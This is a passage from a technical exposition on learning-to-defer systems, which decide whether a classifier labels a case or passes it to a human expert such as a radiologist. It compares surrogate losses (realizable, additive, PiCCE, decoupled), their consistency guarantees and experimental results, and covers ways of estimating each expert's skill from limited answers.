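This reverses the ranking in the counterexample with four kinds of film. The perfect system's loss now approaches 0 as $s$ grows, while the flawed system's loss stays above 0.17 because no output responds to 125 of the films.

Setting the softmax surrogate's reweighting parameter $w$ to 0 would also fix this example. But training would then encourage deferral even on films that the classifier could handle and that a linear deferral rule can't separate from the films the radiologist gets wrong. The realizable surrogate allows either prediction or deferral on such films.

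The proof of realizable consistency has two steps. The first shows that the surrogate limits the system loss. When the system makes a mistake, the action it chose is at least as probable as each correct action. There are at most two correct actions, so their total probability is at most 2/3, and the surrogate is at least $\ln(3/2)$, about 0.41. The system's error rate is therefore at most about 2.5 times its average surrogate loss.

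Second, suppose the class contains a perfect system and is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class. Linear models and common neural networks are closed under scaling. As the constant grows, the probability of the perfect system's chosen action approaches 1 on every film. That action is always correct, so the surrogate loss approaches 0. A model that minimizes the surrogate loss must therefore reach 0, and by the first step it makes no errors.

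### Can one loss have both kinds of consistency?

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss is also Bayes-consistent, and left open the problem of finding any loss with both properties. The 2024 paper answers with a family of losses,

$$c\,\Psi(p_y)+(1-c)\,\Psi(p_y+p_\perp),$$

where $\Psi$ is a decreasing function. The choice $\Psi(t)=-\ln t$ gives the realizable surrogate. The others are $(1-t^q)/q$ with $q$ between 0 and 1, and $1-t$. All of these losses are realizable consistent for classes closed under scaling. When $c$ is the expert's error, the paper also derives $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds for them, and therefore Bayes-consistency, for common linear models and neural networks.

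For the logarithm, however, the proof assumes that the film determines the expert's answer. That excludes experts with side information, such as a radiologist who knows the patient's history. Suppose that pneumonia has a probability of 0.6 on some kind of film, and that the radiologist is right 70% of the time whichever label is true. The optimal rule is to defer. The expected value of the realizable surrogate is

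$$-0.18\ln p_1-0.28\ln(1-p_1)-0.12\ln p_2-0.42\ln(1-p_2),$$

where $p_1$ is the output for pneumonia and $p_2$ the output for no pneumonia. It is smallest at $p_1=0.391$ and $p_2=0.222$, which leaves 0.387 for "defer". The classifier therefore keeps the film and is wrong 40% of the time, although the radiologist would be wrong only 30% of the time. On films like this, the loss leads to the wrong decision whenever the radiologist's accuracy is between 0.60 and about 0.70. With $q=0.7$, the range shrinks to between 0.60 and about 0.61.

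The choice $\Psi(t)=1-t$ does not have this problem. Its expected value at $x$ is

$$1-\sum_k\eta_k\,p_k-\alpha\,p_\perp,$$

which is the error rate of a system that picks its action at random with these probabilities. It is smallest when all the probability is on the action most likely to be right, as the optimal rule requires. The paper's bound for this loss covers any cost $c$ between 0 and 1, and so includes experts with side information. With $K$ labels and a search over all functions, the excess system loss is at most $K+1$ times the excess surrogate loss. One loss can therefore have both kinds of consistency, though the one proposed in 2023 has both only for experts without side information.

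At the minimum of the loss with $\Psi(t)=1-t$, the outputs are 0 or 1, so the hospital can't read the radiologist's accuracy from them. Training can also be slow to correct confident mistakes. If the radiologist misread a film and the model gives the true label a probability of 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's score is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the logarithmic loss.

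### How training gets around the hardness theorem

Realizable consistency is a property of a loss's minimum, but training still has to find that minimum. This is easy for a convex loss, because every local minimum is also a global one. If a convex loss were realizable consistent for linear models, minimizing it would find a perfect linear pair in polynomial time whenever one existed. The hardness theorem rules this out unless NP = RP. The softmax surrogate is convex in the weights of a linear model, so under the same condition it fails on some problems that have a perfect solution.

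The realizable surrogate avoids the contradiction because it is not convex. For a film with two possible labels that the radiologist read correctly, scores of 4 for the true label, 0 for "defer" and 2 for the wrong label give a loss of 0.12. Swapping the scores of the true label and "defer" gives the same loss. Halfway between these two settings, all three scores are 2 and the loss is 0.41. Gradient descent will usually move towards favouring either the true label or "defer", and for a small model that choice may make other films harder to get right.

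This did not happen in Mozannar and colleagues' linear experiments when a perfect solution existed, as gradient descent always reached zero training error. They generated cases from a mixture of Gaussian distributions and drew two random halfspaces, one as the ideal classifier and one as the ideal deferral rule. Where the ideal rule defers, labels were random but the expert was right. A second dataset had no perfect pair of halfspaces. The table shows each method's accuracy on new cases, in per cent.

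| Method | Perfect pair exists | No perfect pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts loss | 99.2 | 77.4 |
| Realizable surrogate | 97.9 | 87.9 |
| One-vs-all loss | 91.8 | 83.9 |
| Compare-confidence | 91.8 | 83.6 |
| Softmax surrogate | 89.1 | 82.8 |
| Deferral by classifier confidence alone | 88.2 | 79.7 |

The figures for the realizable surrogate come from a tuned version, which mixes in ordinary cross-entropy so that the classifier also learns from cases the expert handles. This version is no longer guaranteed to be realizable consistent, so Mozannar and colleagues also tuned its deferral threshold on held-out data.

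The two losses designed to find a perfect pair came closest to finding one. The mixture-of-experts loss had the highest accuracy in the first column but the lowest in the second. With a small image network on CIFAR-10 and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, it reached only 55.0%, compared with 79.5% for the realizable surrogate and 78.5% for the softmax surrogate. The realizable surrogate led the softmax surrogate by about 9 points on the first set of linear data but by only 1 point on CIFAR-10, where the model was more flexible and a perfect system was not guaranteed to exist.

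## Choosing among several experts

With one expert, the deferral rule only decides whether to defer. A hospital with several radiologists must also decide who reads the film. Let $\alpha_j(x)$ be the probability that radiologist $j$ is right on films with features $x$, and let $\beta_j$ be the fee for asking them. By the same reasoning as with one expert, the best system picks the radiologist with the largest $\alpha_j(x)-\beta_j$ and defers to them if

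$$\max_j\big(\alpha_j(x)-\beta_j\big)>\max_k\eta_k(x).$$

The system subtracts each expert's fee from that expert's probability of being right, and defers to the expert with the highest result if it exceeds the classifier's probability of being right. Otherwise, the classifier decides. Suppose a general radiologist has a fee of 0.02 and a chest specialist a fee of 0.12. On one film, the classifier is right with probability 0.80, the generalist with 0.85 and the specialist with 0.93. After subtracting the fees, the generalist scores 0.83 and the specialist 0.81, so the generalist reads the film. If the generalist's probability of being right were 0.75, the specialist would read it.

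The rule uses each radiologist's accuracy separately. Whether two of them tend to make the same mistakes doesn't matter, because only one of them answers. Adding a radiologist can't make the best possible system worse, since the rule can avoid sending them any films, but it can make a trained system worse.

### Rewarding every expert who was right

The softmax surrogate loss extends to $J$ experts by adding one "defer" action for each. The model now has $K+J$ scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities $p_k$ for the labels and $p_{\perp j}$ for the experts. On a past case with answers $m_1,\dots,m_J$, the loss is

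$$-\ln p_y(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}\{m_j=y\}\,\ln p_{\perp j}(x).$$

This is the additive loss, which *When More Experts Hurt* credits to Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick. The paper also notes that Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) cover the same construction with other classification losses in place of the logarithm.

To find its minimum, take all films with the same features $x$. The expected loss is

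$$-\sum_k\eta_k\ln p_k-\sum_j\alpha_j\ln p_{\perp j}.$$

The weights now add up to $1+\sum_j\alpha_j$. As with one expert, the loss is smallest when each action's probability is its share of the total weight:

$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+\sum_j\alpha_j},\qquad p_{\perp j}=\frac{\alpha_j}{1+\sum_j\alpha_j}.$$

Every output has the same denominator, so the largest output belongs to the best action and the loss is Bayes-consistent. However, the denominator grows with every expert who is sometimes right. Montreuil and colleagues give an example with $\eta=(0.6,0.4)$ and an expert who is right with probability 0.9. They add three copies of that expert, which in a hospital might be three colleagues who read every film the same way.

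| Experts | Output for the likelier label | Output for the other label | Output for each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.316 | 0.211 | 0.474 |
| One and three copies | 0.130 | 0.087 | 0.196 |

The best action is the same in both rows, and the copies add no information, yet the gap between the two labels shrinks from 0.105 to 0.043.

The copies also change how much each film counts in training. If $n$ experts were right on a film, its loss has $1+n$ logarithms, and the derivative with respect to the score of action $i$ is $(1+n)p_i$, minus 1 if the action was correct. A film that the radiologist reads correctly contributes two terms without the three copies and five with them, so it counts two and a half times as much. A film that all four misread still contributes one term.

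### Why more experts can make the system worse

*When More Experts Hurt* found that adding experts can make both the classifier and the whole system less accurate. One experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was right on 85% of images from its own five breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Going from 4 to 20 experts adds 80 breeds, or 8% of the classes, on which the best expert's accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. The best possible system's error can therefore fall by up to about 0.8 percentage points, but with the additive loss, the error rose from 42.7% to 48.0%.

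The paper attributes the underfitting to the shrinking label outputs. The denominator is at most 2 with one expert and no fee, but it can reach $J+1$ with $J$ experts, which makes the most likely label harder to tell from its competitors. Earlier work had linked underfitting to consultation fees, which give extra weight to wrong labels. Removing those extra weights doesn't help here, because the denominator grows with the number of experts even when every consultation is free.

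This explanation is incomplete. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores. To minimize the loss in the example, the network has to learn a difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, between the two labels' scores, with or without the copies. The explanation fits the one-vs-all loss even less well, because the label terms in that loss don't involve the experts. Yet its error on the dog images rose even more, from 45.8% to 66.6%. A likelier cause there is the shared network, whose layers must support 20 expert outputs as well as the classifier.

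Montreuil and colleagues emphasize the unequal weights of the cases more. They simulated 24 experts with heavily overlapping knowledge. On 65% of cases, the features carry no information about which of 16 labels is correct, and the experts' accuracies range from 0.75 to 0.99. Whenever a weaker expert is right, every stronger one is right too. On the other 35%, the classifier can be almost certain of the label and the experts are almost always wrong. The best system sends the first group of cases to the strongest expert and has the classifier label the second.

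On an average case from the first group, 19.6 experts are right, so the additive loss has about 20.6 terms. A case the classifier should keep has just over one term on average, so each case it should defer weighs about 20 times as much. A linear model trained on 900 cases reached a system accuracy of 64.6%, although the best possible is above 99%. Sending every case to the strongest expert would have given about 66%.

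Unequal weights are a plausible cause of this failure, but the effect measured in trained models is weaker than the theory allows. Montreuil and colleagues derive an upper limit on the additive loss's curvature, which affects how large a training step can safely be. The limit is 1 when one expert is right and 16.5 when 32 are. In trained models, the average curvature rose only from 0.82 with one expert to 1.12 with 32, and the average gradient size hardly changed.

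### Rewarding one expert per case

The remedy in *When More Experts Hurt* is to reward only one expert on each case. Choosing the expert with the highest score, and rewarding them only if they were right, can make the loss jump when another expert takes the lead, and gradient descent can't handle such jumps. For example, suppose two radiologists have almost equal scores on a film that only the first read correctly. If the second one's score moves slightly ahead, the reward term disappears and the loss jumps.

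The paper's solution is to choose only among the experts who were right. It calls the method PiCCE, for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". With a softmax, the loss is

$$-\ln p_y(x)-\max_{j:\,m_j=y}\ln p_{\perp j}(x),$$

without the second term if every expert was wrong. There is no jump when the chosen expert changes, because both experts have the same score at that moment. Each case now contributes at most two terms. The weights for a given $x$ add up to 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, which is never above 2. In the example with three exact copies, the label outputs return to 0.316 and 0.211.

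The table gives system errors in per cent, averaged over three runs. The experts are simulated for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 and are real human annotators for MiceBone and Chaoyang (a set of tissue images).

| Data | Experts | Additive | One-vs-all | PiCCE with softmax | PiCCE with one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 | 42.74 | 45.77 | 42.10 | 42.41 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 48.00 | 66.56 | 41.32 | 42.25 |
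| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 18.48 | 19.46 | 18.32 | 19.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 21.13 | 22.91 | 18.11 | 18.63 |
| MiceBone | 2 | 15.17 | 14.91 | 15.23 | 14.06 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 16.72 | 16.72 | 13.35 | 13.03 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 1.32 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Chaoyang | 8 | 3.35 | 2.48 | 2.04 | 1.02 |

PiCCE makes little difference with two experts but a large difference with many. On the dog images, its softmax version gained 0.78 points from the additional experts, close to the most they could add. The problem remained on Chaoyang, where the softmax version's error rose from 1.22% to 2.04%.

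PiCCE is Bayes-consistent under a condition on how the experts' knowledge overlaps. One expert must be the most accurate on the case, and adding that expert to any group of the others must raise the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding any other expert would. The paper describes this condition as natural because the best expert usually knows something the others don't.

The condition can fail for ordinary-looking experts. Suppose that, of 100 similar films, radiologist B reads 60 correctly and radiologist C reads the other 40 correctly. Radiologist A reads 65 correctly, 30 of B's and 35 of C's. If the classifier would be right on fewer than 60, A should read these films. When A has the highest score and B the next highest, PiCCE rewards deferring to A on 65 films, to B on 30 and to C on 5. When B is first and C second, it rewards deferring to B on 60 and to C on 40.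 The second ranking spreads the rewards over fewer actions, and its lowest loss is 0.12 smaller per film. Minimizing PiCCE therefore sends the films to B, who makes five more errors per hundred than A.

### How a rare specialist disappears

PiCCE can also go wrong when the condition holds. Montreuil and colleagues show why with its gradient. If $j^*$ is the expert whom the loss rewards, the derivative with respect to the score of action $i$ is

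$$2p_i-\mathbf{1}\{i=y\}-\mathbf{1}\{i=\perp_{j^*}\}.$$

For any other expert who was also right, both indicators are zero and the derivative is $2p_i$. This is positive, so a gradient step lowers that expert's score, just as it would if they had been wrong. Suppose a generalist and a specialist both read a film correctly, with outputs of 0.30 for the generalist and 0.20 for the specialist. The derivatives are −0.40 and +0.40, so the generalist's score rises, the specialist's falls, and the generalist is more likely to be chosen next time.

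Montreuil and colleagues tested this with two simulated experts and two labels. On 85% of cases, the classifier can be right with probability 0.90 and neither expert is useful. The remaining 15% are rare cases, on which the classifier and the generalist are each right with probability 0.60 and the specialist with probability 0.75. Out of 100 rare cases, both experts are right on 55, only the specialist on 20, only the generalist on 5, and neither on 20. The generalist is therefore also right on most of the rare cases that the specialist gets right.

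In five runs, each with 7,000 training cases, the PiCCE system never sent a rare case to the specialist. Its accuracy was 84.3%, below the 85.5% that the best classifier would reach without any expert. Systems trained with the one-vs-all loss and the asymmetric softmax sent about 99% of the rare cases to the specialist and reached 87.5% accuracy. The system trained with the additive loss sent all the rare cases to the specialist, but only because it deferred 87% of all cases, and its accuracy was 55.4%.

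This result does not contradict the consistency theorem. With two experts, the theorem's condition requires only that the specialist be more accurate than the generalist on rare cases. PiCCE has two local minima on such a case. The weights on the specialist and the generalist are 0.75 and 0.05 at the minimum where the specialist is ahead, and 0.20 and 0.60 at the one where the generalist is ahead. The loss is 0.26 lower at the first minimum, so the global minimum correctly favors the specialist. But gradient descent can settle in the second minimum once the generalist is ahead. The generalist probably gets ahead early because they are right three times as often as the specialist on common cases.

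### The decoupled loss

Montreuil and colleagues propose to stop the experts competing, both with one another and with the labels. Their decoupled loss keeps a softmax over the $K$ labels and gives each expert a separate sigmoid output $u_j(x)$, as in the version for one expert. With $t_j=1$ if expert $j$ was right and 0 otherwise, it is

$$-\ln p_y(x)-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(t_j\ln u_j(x)+(1-t_j)\ln\big(1-u_j(x)\big)\Big).$$

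The derivative for the score of label $k$ is $p_k-\mathbf{1}\{k=y\}$, as in ordinary classification. The derivative for expert $j$'s score is $\frac{\lambda}{J}(u_j-t_j)$. If the generalist and the specialist are both right, both of their scores rise. At the minimum, $p_k=\eta_k$ and $u_j=\alpha_j$ for any number of experts. The system then compares the largest $p_k$ with the largest $u_j$. The hospital can first subtract each radiologist's fee from $u_j$.

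The loss averages the experts' terms instead of adding them. If the hospital replaces each expert with four copies that have identical outputs, each term has a quarter of its previous weight and the total stays the same. The weight $\lambda$ therefore sets how strongly the experts as a group influence the layers they share with the classifier.

Montreuil and colleagues also bound the excess system loss. If the decoupled loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum over all functions, the system loss is within

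$$\max\big\{\sqrt{2},\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\big\}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

of its own. At a given $x$, the excess decoupled loss is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far each estimated distribution is from the true one. Pinsker's inequality converts these into errors in the probabilities. If the excess is $\varepsilon$, no class probability is off by more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, and no expert's accuracy by more than $\sqrt{J\varepsilon/(2\lambda)}$. A wrong choice between two actions can happen only if the errors in their two estimates together cover the gap between them, so it costs at most twice the larger error. That gives the bound for one $x$, and averaging over all cases preserves it.

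The factor for the decoupled loss does not depend on the number of experts $J$ if $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $J$. For the additive loss, the factor is $\sqrt{2(J+1)}$. With 24 experts, that is 7.1, compared with 1.4 for the decoupled loss at $\lambda=24$. At $\lambda=1$, however, the decoupled factor is 6.9, only slightly lower than the additive one. The two losses are also on different scales, so a given $\varepsilon$ may be easier to reach with one than with the other. The one-vs-all loss has a factor of $\sqrt2$ for any number of experts, but it still did badly on the dog images. The bound limits the harm from a given training error, not the size of that error.

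### How well the decoupled loss works

In the test with 24 overlapping experts, the decoupled system's error was 0.0002 above the lowest possible. The excess was 0.238 for PiCCE, 0.294 for one-vs-all, 0.304 for the asymmetric softmax and 0.348 for the additive loss. In the test with the rare specialist, the decoupled system, one-vs-all and the asymmetric softmax all reached 87.5%.

On CIFAR-10, Montreuil and colleagues simulated experts whose accuracy did not depend on the image. The best was right 70% of the time, the next 69%, and so on. These experts help only on the few images where the classifier is less than 70% sure. The table gives percentages averaged over four runs. The classifier's accuracy is measured on all images, including those the system defers to an expert.

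| Loss | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts | Classifier accuracy, 32 experts | Coverage, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 95.7 |
| Classifier trained alone | 91.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 100 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 79.8 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 63.6 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 78.3 | 68.0 | 48.4 |
| Additive | 81.5 | 71.2 | 87.2 | 30.5 |

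Only the decoupled system did better than a classifier without any experts. PiCCE was again stable as the number of experts grew, but it deferred over a third of the images to people less accurate than its classifier. With 32 experts, the additive system's classifier was still right on 87.2% of images, so most of the system's loss came from deferring too much, not from underfitting.

With the asymmetric softmax, the classifier deteriorated most, probably because errors about all 32 experts affect the updates for every label except the top one.

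The comparison with one-vs-all and the asymmetric softmax is not entirely even, because both losses give each expert's term a weight of 1, while the decoupled loss gave each expert a weight of $1/(2J)$, which is 1/64 with 32 experts. This difference may explain part of the other losses' decline. Montreuil and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ on Fashion-MNIST. With eight experts and $\lambda=8$, which also gives each expert a weight of 1, the decoupled loss had an error of 4.2%, compared with 4.7% for one-vs-all and between 6.5% and 7.0% for the additive loss. Any loss that trains each expert's output separately thus seems to gain much of the advantage over the additive loss.

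The Fashion-MNIST experiments also separate the effect of the loss from that of the network. Eight simulated specialists were each right on 90% of images in two to four classes and on 10% of the rest. Montreuil and colleagues duplicated this panel to get 16 and 32 experts. The decoupled loss beat the additive loss in all 36 comparisons that matched network type, number of experts and random seed. Its lead was 2.2 to 2.5 points even when the classifier and the experts' outputs had separate networks. The additive system was already behind with the original eight experts, and duplication did little further damage here, lowering its accuracy by about 1 point at most between 8 and 32 experts.

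Consultation fees made the differences larger. When expert $j$ had a fee of $0.6/j$, the decoupled system's errors and fees totaled 0.077, compared with 0.084 for a classifier alone. Every other deferral loss in the comparison did worse than the classifier.

With real human answers, the losses perform much closer to one another. On CIFAR-10H with 20 experts, the decoupled system was right on 96.0% of images, the one-vs-all system on 95.7%, PiCCE on 95.5%, the additive system on 95.4% and the asymmetric softmax on 94.8%. A classifier alone reached 88.9%. Each expert was a slot that a different annotator could fill on each image, so no method could learn what a particular person was good at. In an early set of runs, the additive loss's classifier accuracy fell to an average of 74% with 20 experts, but it always stayed above 88% in a larger set of 45 runs.

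Another test used five trained models as experts to predict forest type from terrain data. The decoupled system reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a separately trained classifier and 90.8% for PiCCE. The decoupled system's own classifier would have reached 94.1% if it had decided every case, so joint training improved the classifier, but deferring to the experts lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The experts were trained on the same cases as the deferral system, which may have made them look more accurate than they were on new cases.

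All of these losses also require every expert's answer on every training case. A hospital with 20 radiologists would have to get each training film read 20 times, and repeat the process whenever their skills changed.

### Finding a perfect system with several experts

The decoupled loss's bound assumes a search over all functions. A small model needs a different guarantee, such as realizable consistency, which ensures that minimizing the loss finds a perfect system if the model class contains one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend it to several experts. Let $n$ be the number of experts who were right on a case, and let $h$ again be the action that the system takes. Without fees, the system loss equals

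$$(1-n)\,\mathbf{1}\{h\neq y\}+\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}\mathbf{1}\{h\neq y\text{ and }h\neq\perp_j\}.$$

If the system announces the true label, every term is zero. If it defers to an expert who was right, the first term is $1-n$ and the sum is $n-1$, so the loss is 0. For any other action, the sum is $n$ and the loss is 1.

As with one expert, a decreasing function $\Psi$ makes the expression smooth:

$$(1-n)\,\Psi(p_y)+\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}\Psi(p_y+p_{\perp j}).$$

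For one expert, $\Psi(t)=-\ln t$ gave the realizable surrogate. The logarithm no longer works with two or more experts, because $1-n$ is negative when $n$, the number of experts who were right, is at least two. Training can then lower the loss without limit by pushing the true label's probability towards zero. Suppose two radiologists read a film correctly, and the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to each of them, $10^{-9}$ to the true label and nearly all the rest to a wrong label. The loss is $\ln 10^{-9}-2\ln 0.001$, or −6.9, which is lower than the loss of 0 for a model that is certain of the true label.

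Mao and colleagues therefore add a condition that $\Psi(t)$ must approach 1 as $t$ approaches 0, as well as approaching 0 as $t$ approaches 1. The logarithm fails it because it grows without limit near 0. The simplest function that satisfies it is $\Psi(t)=1-t$, which turns the whole loss into

$$1-p_y-\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}p_{\perp j},$$

the total probability on actions that would have been wrong. This is zero only if all the probability is on correct actions. A perfect system can get as close to zero as we like if the model class allows larger scores. Mao and colleagues also prove an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound for this loss, which makes it Bayes-consistent as well.

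This loss has the strongest guarantees in this comparison for a restricted model class, but it had the lowest system accuracy of all the losses that Montreuil and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and on the forest data. On CIFAR-10, the system deferred every image and was right on 70.3% of them, while its classifier was no better than guessing. If $S$ is the total probability on correct actions, the gradients that raise their scores add up to $S(1-S)$, which is tiny when $S$ is near zero. An untrained classifier is right on one image in ten and the best expert on seven in ten, so training probably moves the probability to the experts first. After that, the true label's probability is so small that its score hardly changes, even on images that the experts get wrong. Every loss in that experiment used the same optimizer settings, and this one might do better with settings tuned for it.

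### Asking more than one expert

A hospital can also send a difficult film to several radiologists and combine their answers, for instance by majority vote. The experts' individual accuracies are then no longer enough to find the best action. Montreuil and colleagues have extended learning to defer so that a case can go to the $k$ best experts.

Suppose a certain kind of film has two possible labels, and three radiologists each label 80% of these films correctly and charge a fee of 0.02. The expected loss from asking one of them is 0.22. If the three make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right with probability 0.896, and the expected loss is 0.104 plus 0.06 in fees, or 0.164. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time and the expected loss is 0.26. The values of $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are the same in both cases, so to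 choose a panel, the hospital also needs to know how often its radiologists are wrong on the same film.

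## Estimating an expert's skill case by case

A deferral system has to learn $\alpha_j(x)$, the probability that radiologist $j$ is right on films with features $x$, from that radiologist's past answers. An average accuracy for each radiologist would be much cheaper to obtain, but it hides the differences that make deferral useful. Suppose half of the films show support devices:

| | Films with devices | Films without devices | Average |
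|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Radiologist B | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Classifier | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the hospital goes by the averages, it lets the classifier decide every film and gets 90% right. It gets 95% right if A reads the films with devices and B reads the others.

Real differences are often smaller. In CIFAR-10H, Mozannar and Sontag found that the average annotator correctly labeled 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. Measuring such differences takes many answers. With 100 readings of one kind of film, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. Measuring three radiologists that precisely on twenty kinds of film takes 6,000 readings. A neural network needs fewer because it applies what it learns from one kind of film to similar ones.

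### Filling in missing answers

A hospital with many labelled films but few expert readings can train a model on those readings to predict when the radiologist errs, then use the model's predictions for the films the radiologist hasn't read. This is called imputation.

Mozannar and Sontag tested it on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty people's answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They simulated an average annotator by drawing one of these answers at random for each image, and this simulated expert was 95.2% accurate. They used half of these images for training and half for testing. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had true labels but no human answers, so they trained a model on the 5,000 training images with answers to predict whether the annotator would be wrong on each of the 50,000. They then used the softmax surrogate to train the deferral system on all 55,000 images.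 The table gives percentages averaged over ten random splits.

| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on the images it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 96.29 | 51.67 | 99.20 |
| Training on the 50,000, then fine-tuning on the 5,000 | 96.03 | 60.81 | 98.11 |
| Compare-confidence | 95.09 | 79.48 | 96.09 |

Compare-confidence did no better than the annotator alone, while imputation did about one point better. Fine-tuning without the filled-in answers came within 0.26 points of imputation, so most of the gain doesn't depend on them. Imputation also deferred 48% of the images, compared with 21% for compare-confidence. A penalty of about 0.04 per deferral would have cancelled imputation's lead, unless retraining with the penalty had changed the system's behaviour. The error model had few mistakes to learn from, since 5,000 answers at this accuracy contain only about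 240.

Yes-or-no predictions can also distort the expert's skill. If a radiologist is right on 80% of a certain kind of film, the best yes-or-no prediction is "right" every time. The filled-in data then show a radiologist who never errs on such films, and the system defers them even if the classifier is right on 90%. Using the predicted probability $\hat\alpha(x)$ instead avoids this. The softmax surrogate for an unanswered film becomes

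$$-\ln p_y(x)-\hat\alpha(x)\ln p_\perp(x),$$

which has the same expected value as the original loss if $\hat\alpha(x)$ is correct.

*Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) uses semi-supervised learning, which trains the model of the expert on both cases the expert has answered and cases they haven't. In a typical method of this kind, the model labels the unanswered films it is most confident about, then learns to give altered copies of those films the same labels. The trained model can supply artificial expert answers for any deferral loss. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) notes that this approach has no theoretical grounding. A confident mistake about the radiologist can reinforce itself because the model trains on it.

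*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of training a deferral rule. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. If the set for a film is {pneumonia, collapsed lung}, the hospital needs a radiologist who can tell those two apart, and skill on other labels hardly matters. The method uses a small set of the experts' past answers to choose that radiologist. On two datasets with several experts, it matched or beat learned deferral rules when data were scarce, with up to 91.3% fewer expert answers. Its estimate of skill is coarser than $\alpha_j(x)$ because it treats two films with the same set of plausible labels alike, even if one is much harder to read.

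### Asking one expert per case

The hospital can also choose which answers to collect. Charusaie and colleagues' algorithm asks a single expert about the cases where candidate models of that expert disagree. With several experts, the hospital must also choose whom to ask. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that asks at most one expert per training case. The main version of this algorithm learns only the deferral rule and treats an already trained classifier as one of the experts.

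The algorithm starts with a large set of candidate deferral rules and goes through the labelled cases one at a time:

1. It picks one of the $J$ experts at random, each with probability $1/J$.
2. It computes how much the remaining candidates disagree about that expert on this case. The measure is the largest difference between any two candidates in the part of the surrogate loss that belongs to the expert, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
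3. It asks the expert with a probability $p$ equal to that difference.
4. If it asks, it gives the answer a weight of $J/p$ to make up for the answers it didn't collect.
5. It discards candidates whose estimated loss is clearly above the best one's.

With three radiologists and $p=0.5$, an answer counts six times. The weights keep the estimated loss of each candidate correct on average.

DeSalvo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best candidate survives and the chosen one's expected surrogate loss approaches it at a rate of roughly $J/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ cases. They also bound the expected number of questions by a constant times

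$$\mathcal{E}^*T+O\big((J+1)\sqrt{T\log T}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{E}^*$ is the best candidate's surrogate loss. The constant depends on the loss function and on how quickly the candidates come to agree. The bound also assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. If $\mathcal{E}^*$ is zero, four times as many films require only about twice as many questions. That case is very special, though. When two experts are right on the same film, the surrogate rewards both, and they can't both have a probability near 1, so the loss stays above zero. The term that grows in proportion to $T$ therefore disappears only if exactly one expert is right on nearly every film.

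In tests on ten standard datasets, the algorithm was about as accurate as a method that asks every expert about every case. It used 35–40% as many expert answers on datasets with two labels and less than 30% as many on the others. Each dataset had one simulated expert per label, who was always right on cases with that label and guessed on the rest. Most of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case, which alone caps the share at 50% with two experts and at 4% with 26, the largest panel. The algorithm was compared only with asking everyone, so the tests don't show how much the disagreement measure adds over asking one expert at random.

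### Experts the system has never seen

A system that has learned the accuracies of two radiologists, $\alpha_1(x)$ and $\alpha_2(x)$, can't defer to a third who joins the hospital later. Tailor and colleagues assume that the newcomer comes from the same population as the radiologists in the training data, with similar schooling and certification. The optimal rule then stays the same, except that the expert's accuracy becomes $\alpha(x,e)$, where $e$ is the expert on duty.

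The simplest approach is to train on the answers of many radiologists and treat them as one average expert. Suppose that, on a certain kind of film, half of the radiologists are right 95% of the time, the other half 55%, and the classifier 80%. The average expert is right 75% of the time, so the system never defers and is right 80% of the time. If it could tell the two groups apart, it would defer whenever someone from the better group was on duty and be right 87.5% of the time.

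Tailor and colleagues describe the radiologist on duty with a context set, a few films that the radiologist has already read and whose true labels are known. The system trains on many radiologists, each with a context set, and learns to turn such a set into a deferral rule. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. One version fine-tunes the deferral rule on a new radiologist's context set. The other feeds the set into a network that also looks for films in it that resemble the current one. The training loss is the softmax surrogate summed over the radiologists who read each film, with a deferral score that depends on both the film and the radiologist. The researchers prove that this loss is Bayes-consistent, and it doesn't require every radiologist to read every film. In experiments on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, the systems still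 performed well when the experts differed more from one another.

A context set can't reveal much about rare kinds of film, however. Someone who reads 20 films of one kind and gets 15 right has an estimated accuracy of 0.75 with a standard error of about 0.10. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) deals with this by combining the newcomer's few answers with a prior expectation, separately for each label. If the prior is worth ten past films with eight right, and the newcomer reads five pneumonia films and gets three right, the estimate for pneumonia is (8+3)/(10+5), or 0.73. Let $a_k$ be the estimate for label $k$. If the expert's chance of being right depends only on the label, their accuracy on a given film is

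$$\hat\alpha(x)=\sum_k\eta_k(x)\,a_k .$$

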